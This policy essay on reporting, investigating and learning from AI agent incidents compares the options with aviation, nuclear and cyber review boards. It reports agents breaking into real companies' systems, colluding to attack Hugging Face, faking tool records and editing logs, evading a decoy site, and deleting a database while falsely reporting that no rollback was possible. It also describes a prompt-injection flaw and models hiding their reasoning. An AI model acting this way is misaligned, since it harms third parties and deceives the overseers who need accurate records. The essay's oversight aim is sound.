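Google's delay had a different cause. During a hacking exercise in May, its Gemini model got into systems belonging to three real companies. The outside evaluator Irregular ran the exercise, as it had for Anthropic, and the fictional target again had a real company's name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public code repository in the other two. Irregular says it told the developers involved in late July. Google contacted the three companies but said nothing publicly until 18 September.

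Google attributed this to mistaken identity, not misalignment. Its head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had stopped each time and had "acted appropriately", according to press reports relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google has a point, since a model that stops when it realises its mistake is much less worrying than one that carries on.

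But whether the model was misaligned is a conclusion about the cause, and Google was using it to decide whether anyone else needed to know about the event. Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems were behind similar incidents at other developers. That was useful to anyone running such tests, however well Gemini behaved. OpenAI's own voluntary reporting framework, published two days before Google's admission, is also about misalignment, so it could leave a similar gap.

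The UK AI Security Institute reported its incident much faster. Its agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and it announced this on 4 August. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute is a government body with no product to sell, so it has less to lose by being candid. It also noticed the problem within days, while OpenAI had to search old records to find the Medicare breach.

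### Four ways to collect reports

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a system by seven choices, and each row below except the first covers one of them. The columns are four designs that governments could use for AI.

| | Compulsory and public | Compulsory and confidential | Voluntary with a safe harbour | Victims and outsiders |
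|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example | US stock market rules on cyberattacks | State laws on frontier developers | NASA's aviation system | Public incident databases |
| Policy goal | Accountability | Accountability, some learning | Learning | Accountability, and finding what companies missed |
| Who reports to whom | Company to the public | Company to a regulator | Staff or company to a neutral body | Anyone affected, to a database or the press |
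| Type of incident | Fixed by law | Fixed by law | Whatever the reporter thinks useful | Whatever shows from outside |
| How far the risk went | Mostly actual harm | Harm, or near-misses if the law says so | Mostly near-misses and hazards | Harm and visible near-misses |
| Enforcement | Penalties | Penalties | None | None |
| Anonymity | Open | Confidential | Confidential, names removed later | Reporter's choice; company often named |
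| What follows | Disclosure, lawsuits | Questions, audits, summaries | Alerts and shared lessons | Publicity, sometimes an investigation |

Compulsory public reports suit events that customers and victims need to know about quickly, rather than in an annual summary. They work badly for near-misses, because a company's lawyers will draft every sentence and, if nobody was hurt, there may be no outsider who can say what the lawyers left out.

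Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank with a regulator, but other developers then depend on the regulator to pass the lesson on. Companies are most likely to report near-misses under a voluntary scheme, though those with something to hide are least likely to report under one. When OpenAI announced its own framework, some safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that a voluntary scheme wouldn't go far enough.

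Outsiders can report incidents without a company's permission, but they see only the activity that becomes public. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes agent activity that people find on the public internet. In October 2026, it reported that models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, along with Grok 4.5, had tried to get past bot checks and registration on a US Environmental Protection Agency site during benchmark runs. It did not establish that any succeeded. These developers were absent from the summer's disclosures, so outside reports can cover companies that don't report incidents themselves. In another case that month, though, Transluce could not identify the model or its operator.

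Companies can also miss incidents that outsiders would recognise, and many agent operators are not AI developers. Matias and Zhang note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments.

Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for learning and accountability because the two call for conflicting designs. Separate systems wouldn't be excessive by aviation's standards, since the FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government departments, because no single group sees all the harm.

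For AI, the most promising combination is probably a short compulsory notice from companies to a regulator, a separate confidential channel for staff, and a way for outsiders to report. The notice would reveal serious events that a company would prefer to hide. The staff channel would collect warnings that fall below the threshold for a notice, such as the notes that agents left one another in May. Outside reports would show what the other two had missed.

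The staff channel needs a host that AI workers trust and that understands their reports. The FAA chose NASA as its host because NASA doesn't penalize the people it takes reports from. The three federal agencies that now take voluntary reports also meet this condition, since none of them fines AI developers. But one of them, the NSA, is an intelligence agency, and an engineer might hesitate to share a secret with it.

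### What a safe harbour would have to protect

A safe harbour for AI companies could use most of the FAA's conditions. The company would have to show that it didn't intend the event, that nobody suffered serious harm, that it hadn't recently had the same failure, and that it reported the event within days of when it should have known about it.

The protection itself is harder to copy. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it. The state laws don't fine AI developers for the incident itself, so waiving such a fine would offer them nothing. Companies fear private lawsuits, so a useful safe harbour would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them demand logs and question witnesses. If it also protected the facts in the report, a company could hide an embarrassing fact by reporting it.

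Staff would need separate protection from being fired for using the confidential channel. NASA's method of removing names from reports would protect them less well than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, but perhaps six people saw a particular training run, so their manager could still guess who filed the report.

Victims may reasonably object to any leniency. The aviation rule partly addresses this by excluding accidents, so a company loses its protection once somebody is seriously hurt.

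### When the other side may publish

Companies sometimes report an incident because staying silent is no longer safe. In October 2026 an evaluation company called Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that didn't exist. They probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated named members of staff. Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and says the agents accessed no private data.

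Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, though no law required them to. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, admires how much Trajectory admitted, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, watch it actively and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish.

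That explanation is plausible, since an omission would have been obvious within hours. It is also appealing for near-misses, because it doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations could improve their reputations by being open.

The mechanism needs a second party that has noticed the event and wants to talk about it. Epoch, which writes about AI for a living, was one. The two companies that Anthropic reached about its July cases hadn't noticed anything, and the three companies in Google's cases didn't make them public before the press did. A business that has just lost control of its systems may want to keep quiet as much as the developer does. The prospect of publication can also put pressure on the victim, as when officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

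Neely compares such reports to Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers long before governments regulated them. But insurers could refuse to cover a bad ship, while Epoch's only sanction was to publish a web page, which would matter less to a developer that cared less about criticism.

### Measuring silence

The number of reports is a poor guide to whether people are speaking up. In the first half of 2025, monthly submissions to a US charter-flight reporting programme fell from 210 to 146, while rule violations fell from six to none. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, lists safer flying and the end of winter among the possible reasons. But because the number of reports to NASA stayed high, it thinks people may simply have reported less to the charter programme.

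A developer can estimate how many events go unrecorded by comparing two sources. Suppose automated monitors catch 100 boundary crossings in a quarter, staff report 60, and 30 events appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported 30% of the events the monitors caught. If they notice and report other events at the same rate, their 60 reports imply about 200 events in total. The two lists together contain 130, so about 70 went unrecorded.

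The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, but a dramatic event is more likely to appear on both lists, so the true number of missing events is probably higher. The 30% figure is still worth tracking each quarter. If it drops sharply after a reorganisation or a dismissal while the monitors stay the same, staff have probably become less willing to report.

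## Preserving evidence and finding causes

Once somebody reports a near-miss, investigators have to work out why it happened. They have only the records that the AI agent's developer or operator stored, because an agent leaves no wreckage as a crashed aircraft does. Routine deletion removes many of these records within weeks, and the people repairing the system can destroy others on the first day.

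### What to keep and how it gets lost

| Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the same model does the same thing again | Developers update or retire models |
| Instructions, including the developer's standing ones | Whether the agent broke an instruction or never received it | Teams edit instructions without saving the old text |
| Full action logs, with tool results and written reasoning | What happened, in what order | Deletion schedules, crashes, tampering |
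| Tool permissions | What the agent could have done, as well as what it did | Staff withdraw access after the event without recording what it was |
| Monitoring alerts | What people could have known, and when | Staff close alerts as false alarms, and old ones expire |
| Human decisions | Why somebody let the agent continue | People decide in calls and chats, and nobody writes down the reason |
| Training history | Whether training rewarded similar behaviour | Teams replace tasks and graders, and companies treat the records as trade secrets |

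Deletion schedules are a particular problem because people often discover agent incidents late. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for no storage. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to notice its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, and Anthropic found a January break-in only in August. Both companies still had the records, but a small business on a 30-day schedule would have had nothing to search.

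Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised software service in July 2026, it erased the agents' first message board. Its responders had rightly saved the old service's storage first, but METR still saw only one agent's transcript from before the rebuild.

An agent can damage the record too. METR estimates that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity disappeared when their computing environments reset. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited log files they could access. This didn't affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded them separately. That is a good reason to keep at least one copy of the log where the agent can't alter it.

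### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's own explanation of a mistake is weak evidence of the cause, though it is the quickest to get. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, Fortune reported that the agent admitted to panicking when a query came back empty. A language model answers a question about its earlier actions by producing a plausible explanation from the text in front of it, with little or no access to the process that produced the earlier command. People often say they panicked when they explain a mistake, so a model trained on human writing may well say the same whatever the cause. Lemkin could check the agent's separate claim that a rollback wouldn't work, which was false, but nobody can check whether it panicked.

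Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, since it can reveal a plan. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer. They also cite an OpenAI experiment showing that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. Anthropic learned to be careful with such reasoning in 2026, when reruns undermined its first interpretation of the Mythos 5 break-in.

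At OpenAI, the agents' reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the record of their actions. METR found many agents interested in faking their actions but no evidence that any tried to fake their reasoning. METR isn't sure why the agents assumed the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, so investigators shouldn't count on agents making the same assumption next time.

An agent's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis to test. Suppose an investigator suspects that Replit's agent deleted the database because the order to freeze changes was too far back in a long conversation. The investigator could restart the same model 100 times from just before the deletion, with a dummy database, and repeat the order in half the runs. If the agent deletes the data in 20 of the 50 ordinary runs but only one of the 50 with the reminder, the distance probably mattered. If the counts are similar, the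 explanation is probably wrong. The test needs the exact model, its settings and the full log, so the investigator can't run it once any of these is lost.

### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. It sorts the causes of an agent incident into three groups.

- System factors are choices made in building the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
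- Contextual factors belong to the particular job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could find.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's processing. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound plan wrongly. The term doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

Processing errors are the last step before the harm, and system and contextual factors make them more likely. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. The scaffolding had failed to filter the email, and the context included an inbox that strangers could write to. It was unclear from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its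 user or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway.

The Replit deletion leaves similar gaps.

| Group | What public accounts establish | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| System | Replit's product let the agent change live data during a freeze | Whether training had favoured finishing a task over obeying an instruction; what Replit's standing instructions said about deletion |
| Context | Lemkin had told the agent repeatedly to leave things alone; one database served both testing and live use | Whether the model's input still contained the freeze order; whether a query really came back empty, and why |
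| Processing | The agent deleted the data, then wrongly said that a rollback would fail | Whether it overlooked the order, misread the empty result, or went ahead despite mentioning the order in its reasoning |

The open questions matter because the right fix depends on the answers. If the order had dropped out of the model's input, Replit could make the scaffolding repeat it at every step. If the order was there and the agent overrode it, more reminders would probably do little, and the protection would have to be outside the model. Separate databases help in both cases, so Replit could sensibly build them before anyone had found the full cause. But they don't protect anything else the agent can reach, such as a customer's email account.

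The framework covers decisions by the agent's supervisors less well. The aviation system that Ezell and colleagues describe as a model has separate levels for supervision and the organisation, but their three groups don't. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a test continue in June, for instance, their advice was neither a design choice nor an input to the agent. Sidhu and colleagues cover such decisions better. They want organisations to preserve records of who had to approve what, how staff escalated problems, which safeguards were supposed to be in place and what risks the organisation had assumed.

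### Stopping too early

An investigation that ends at "the model went rogue" or "the operator was careless" attributes everything to either the agent's processing or the person who gave it the task. At Replit, blaming the model would have led to a different model and blaming Lemkin to a sterner warning for customers, but neither would have led to separate databases.

An inquiry that stopped too early is usually easy to spot. Its report blames one party and barely mentions the people who designed the system around that party. The only remedy is a reminder to be careful or a newer model. Nobody has tried to reproduce the failure, and the official cause is the one people were already giving on the first day.

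The US transport board, the NTSB, avoided this in its report on TWA Flight 514. It gave the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet as the probable cause, but traced that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures. It then listed contributing factors, including the FAA's slowness to clear up the confusion and the inadequate chart. Dissenting board members put more of the responsibility on air traffic control, but the disagreement mattered less because the list gave the FAA several things to fix whoever was right.

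METR's answer to whether the test itself contributed to the Hugging Face breach is also a chain.

1. By its creators' estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs in ExploitGym, the hacking test, were impossible to break into by the required method.
2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.
3. The tasks involved real software packages, which led agents to the internal service that supplied packages.
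4. All the agents shared that service, so they could see traces of one another and begin to communicate.
5. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days.
6. The agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, so they went looking for information about the scorer.

The chain leaves out OpenAI's monitoring and training, which METR had not agreed to investigate, and the weaknesses at Hugging Face. It still shows several places to intervene. Isolating the agents from one another would probably have prevented the breach in this form. Removing the impossible tasks would have given the agents much less reason to cheat, and could also help in tests that don't use that software service.

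Naming a single root cause has the advantage of giving one team a clear job, whereas a list of 20 contributing causes can spread the blame so thinly that nobody acts. An investigator who finds many causes can avoid that problem by ranking them. A cause belongs near the top if the event would probably not have happened without it, and higher still if it could produce other incidents elsewhere.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

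The Hugging Face breach also tested whether outsiders could investigate an AI developer. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and they agreed terms on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI named its models as the attackers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in total.

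Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period they could study as 7 to 13 July. Formally it began on 26 June, when an agent first took administrator control of the software service, but METR says virtually all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The terms limited the investigators to seven questions:

- which models took part
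- what instructions they had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test contributed (added at OpenAI's request)

The investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and the week after 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters during that week.

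The return visits greatly improved the investigation. OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board, they could trace only three of the 15 about Hugging Face to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and more open search. The investigators then traced 99 of the 100 messages in a new sample to the agents that had probably written them. They also first learned on this visit that agents had falsified tool records. If they had stopped after two days, they would have missed this and had no good way to tell how much else was missing.

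The report corrected the common belief that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers. It also found that more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

METR acknowledges limits to this evidence. The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They also had far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

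That model had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive when it submitted malicious code under an innocent description. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to the investigators, but doubts they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer could have checked a sample of the analysis by repeating it, although it might share some of the faults.

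### Did OpenAI control too much?

On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted the inquiry. The letter cites The New York Times for the claim that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any requests and whether the investigators had unrestricted logs for the whole operation. The episode suited Blumenthal's case for a bill that would require independent audits, but a Republican senator, Josh Hawley, also opened an inquiry and sent Altman 16 questions, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182).

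METR's report supports much of the criticism. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the text. It limited the report to 30 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some figures and methods as trade secrets. It also commented on drafts, which led the investigators to change the emphasis and tone in places. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

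METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relations with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators who rely on developers for future access have a reason to soften their criticism, even when they receive no fee, as in this case.

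The argument for accepting such terms is that without them there would probably have been no outside inquiry. Platformer notes that nobody had required OpenAI to publish this much detail or to let researchers in. The investigators pushed successfully for better data, corrected the account of the agents' motive, and published the terms so readers can judge how much weight to give the findings. METR calls OpenAI's sharing of transcripts with unedited reasoning an "excellent precedent".

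Limited access was better than no access, but mainly for questions about the agents. The report is good evidence of what they did and decent evidence of why. It provides almost no independent evidence about OpenAI's conduct, such as why staff let the June test continue. The arrangement is less attractive as a precedent, because other developers could copy the restrictions and still call the result independent.

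### What the transport board can do

Federal law lets NTSB investigators enter an accident site without an invitation, inspect any related records or facilities, and subpoena witnesses and documents. The board decides which questions to ask and which dates matter. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that the crash may have been a deliberate crime. The FBI then takes the lead.

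The board also controls the evidence. After an accident, an airline must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all its records of the event until the board takes custody or releases them. People may move wreckage to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a duty to copy an affected system before repairing it, and to keep the model available for supervised reruns.

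The board still relies on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites organisations to take part if their staff or products were involved and they can supply technical experts. The FAA takes part by right, but the board excludes lawyers and insurers. Parties help gather facts and may propose findings, but they need the board's permission to release information from the investigation. The board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. A manufacturer facing lawsuits therefore has a conflict of interest, because it helps collect facts that could hurt it. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company decided what the outsiders could see and publish.

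Courts also cannot admit any part of the board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, but they can admit the investigators' separate factual reports, and plaintiffs can gather their own evidence. A similar safe harbour would suit AI companies, since it would protect the analysis without hiding the facts.

An AI version would be harder to run in some ways. An investigator can't demand the records of an AI incident that nobody has disclosed, whereas an airliner crash is public knowledge. Much of the evidence is also commercially valuable, and few people outside the developers can interpret it. But METR's six days suggest that skilled outsiders can learn a great deal quickly, so the shortage of expertise is a better reason to start small than to leave the work to the companies.

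### Proposals for independent AI investigations

Common Dreams, a news site, quotes Arnold and Llerena as saying that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the breach. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR.

METR had set out its own proposal in late July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants developers to log agent misbehaviour routinely and independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, in-depth investigations of the worst incidents. The researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also have versions of the model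 trained without some of that data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. At OpenAI, METR interviewed nine researchers and eventually got nearly complete transcripts, but none of the training-data access it wanted.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. Cost is another reason to be selective. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers. If each needed as much computing as the Hugging Face inquiry, the total cost would be nearly $18 million. Most would need far less, but even a well-funded body would have to choose which incidents to investigate in full.

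GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The EU's reporting rules don't require them. GovAI also recommends specifying the data that frontier developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible for it (agent attribution).

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. Developers would also keep logs longer when an agent handles money, uses someone's accounts or does other risky work, even if nobody has reported a problem. Ezell and colleagues also suggest strict limits on which customers can opt out of storage. The main objection is privacy, because full logs contain people's messages and documents, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not prevent people from being identified.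 As a compromise, developers could delete most conversations fairly soon but keep a record of model versions, permissions, commands and alerts for a year or more. Investigators could often find an incident from that record, but they might not be able to tell what caused it.

It can be hard to tell whose AI agents caused an incident. Hugging Face, for instance, couldn't tell at first whose model had attacked it. Labelling each agent's internet traffic may not be enough, because these agents carried out much of the attack through a computing environment they had hacked, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. To a victim, that traffic would have appeared to come from the customer's machine. Developers therefore also need their own searchable records of which run sent which command. With such records, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents as soon as Hugging Face disclosed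 the breach.

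## Turning findings into changes that last

An investigation can identify every cause of a near-miss and still not prevent the next one, because somebody has to make the changes, check that they work and keep them in place. Organisations tend to be worse at these steps than at investigating.

### Where the lesson gets lost

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided the learning process into 11 steps, from reporting an incident to evaluating what the organisation did about it. They invited the 2,200 members of a Dutch association of safety professionals to rate their organisations on each step, and also shared the survey through personal contacts. They analysed 303 complete responses from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport.

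Fewer organisations had formal procedures for the later stages of the process. Almost all (98%) had one for reporting incidents, but only 53% had one for evaluation. When asked to name their organisation's worst bottleneck, 20% of respondents chose evaluation and 19% chose reporting. Some added that evaluations often checked only whether someone had carried out the fix, not whether it worked.

The researchers grouped the steps into four stages and counted how many respondents thought their organisation performed each stage well: 65% for investigating, 60% for planning a response, 51% for carrying it out and 38% for evaluating it. Multiplying the four gives about 8%, from which they conclude that organisations use less than a tenth of their potential to learn.

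That figure is probably too low. Multiplying assumes that organisations that investigate well are no more likely than others to plan well. In the survey, a single underlying factor explained 70% of the variation in performance scores, so organisations that were good at one step tended to be good at the rest. If the overlap were complete, 38% would do all four stages well. Even then, most organisations would lose the lesson at some stage. The ratings also came from safety staff, who often run the investigations and may rate them generously.

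Drupsteen and colleagues also visited three companies and found no case in which anyone had checked whether a fix prevented later incidents. Planned actions got lost among those from audits and earlier investigations. Nobody had an overview of them, and managers regarded every action as necessary, so which ones went ahead depended on the available time and money. The companies usually chose quick fixes that left the deeper causes in place.

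Later studies give some of the reasons. *Why do organizations not learn from incidents?* (2014) adds a lack of ownership and limited expertise. In England's health service, *Closing investigations* found that rigid timelines could push staff to finish an investigation at the expense of learning from it. Staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* said there were so many investigations that little time was left to act on them, and one called the process "a bit more of a tick box exercise".

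None of these studies covers software, where a company can sometimes ship a fix within days, as Railway did. But AI developers could easily have the same backlog of fixes, since any of the odd episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in September could add to it.

### How the transport board follows a recommendation

The NTSB can compel evidence for its investigations, but it can't order anyone to act on its findings. It publicly tracks each recommendation until it is satisfied with the response or gives up.

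1. Addressee: each recommendation goes to a named organisation that could carry it out, such as the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer.
2. Reply: the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, has 90 days to reply in writing. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable or reasons. The law sets no such deadline for private companies.
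3. Grade: the board assesses the response and gives the recommendation a status, such as "Open—Unacceptable Response".
4. Public record: anyone can look up the recommendation and its status in an online database called CAROL.
5. Closure: the board monitors progress until it closes the recommendation, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The final grades range from "Exceeds Recommended Action" to "Unacceptable Action".

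Title 49 of the U.S. Code adds some pressure from Congress by requiring the board to send lawmakers a list every July. The list covers recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation or the head of the Coast Guard that the board closed as unacceptable in the past year, and it includes any explanation the board received.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 82.2% for 2008 and between 80% and 83% for every year since 1988. Rates this steady are probably calculated from running totals, which would hide a bad year.

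More recent counts by journalists are less favourable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 of the board's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 and found that the board had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. These figures cover different recipients and probably treat unfinished work differently, so they don't prove that the overall rate has fallen, but they suggest that the rate depends heavily on who receives the recommendation.

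Automatic braking for trains shows how long a recommendation can stay open. The board called for it in 1970, after two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut. Railways objected to the cost for decades. Congress required the technology in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and later extended the deadline. The railways finished installing it in December 2020. Because the board persisted, a workable proposal was ready when Congress wanted one, but many people died in preventable crashes during those 50 years.

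The board still relies on persistence. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and the investigation produced 50 recommendations. Six months after the final report, the board's chairwoman insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such crash.

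A good grade doesn't prove that a change made anyone safer. The board checks whether the recipient did what it asked, but according to an archived page of NTSB definitions, it does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. The Dutch survey found the same gap in ordinary companies. Still, AI has nothing as good as the board's system. An outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has completed a promised fix has to search the company's own blog posts. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure and having someone follow up to make sure they do.

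### How nuclear operators police one another

The American nuclear industry built a different system after its own missed warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and confusing instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. Because the reactor was running at low power, it was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to send its other customers new instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

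The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO collects reports of events from every plant, picks out those that could happen elsewhere, and sends all the operators an account of each with recommendations. It has three ways of getting operators to act on them.

About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends a couple of weeks inspecting the plant. Among other things, it checks whether the plant has carried out recommendations from earlier events elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

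The grades create peer pressure. INPO keeps them from the public but discusses them when the industry's chief executives meet each year, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The others have good reason to care, as the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. One serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law makes all reactor owners share the cost if damages exceed the plant's own insurance.

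Poor grades also cost the companies money, because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

These methods had little effect at first at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised the management for years in the 1980s. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board of directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. The peer pressure seems to have needed the backing of a regulator that could close the plant.

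American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since INPO began its work, but federal rules, training and equipment improved in the same period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Its inspections also missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure.

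AI developers have parts of this system. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives an outsider access to its records and staff, which is a start on inspections, but each developer chooses its own inspector and there is no common grade. There is also some peer pressure, since OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. This pressure is likely to be weaker than in nuclear power, because AI developers compete for the same customers and may gain from a rival's embarrassment. Most electricity companies in 1979 had a regional monopoly and lost nothing by helping a neighbour.

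No insurer covers all the leading AI developers and ties their premiums to a shared inspection, so insurance doesn't press them to act on findings. No American regulator can revoke a developer's licence, because developers don't need one. Large customers might partly fill both gaps. A bank or a government department could refuse to buy an AI agent unless the developer showed that it had acted on the failures other developers had reported.

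### The board that lost its members

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to review serious hacks, loosely modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board. Its members were government officials and unpaid private experts. Greene (2025), who led the drafting of the order and later served on the board, describes its record in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*

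The board completed three reviews, and the last had a visible effect. It covered a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and took tens of thousands of messages from senior US officials' accounts. The board's March 2024 report, quoted by SecurityWeek, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority. The board could not punish Microsoft or even make it cooperate, so public criticism from a credible source can evidently change how a very large company behaves. It presumably helped that the victims included one of Microsoft's biggest customers.

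In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The stated reason was to end "the misuse of resources", according to a memo quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies.

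That investigation was the clearest loss. The Record reported that Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, later asked repeatedly why the government didn't know more about the hacks. The review might have struggled anyway, because the Salt Typhoon hackers were still inside the networks and Greene advises boards to wait until an incident is over before reviewing it. But dismissing the members ended any chance of resuming the review later with the same people.

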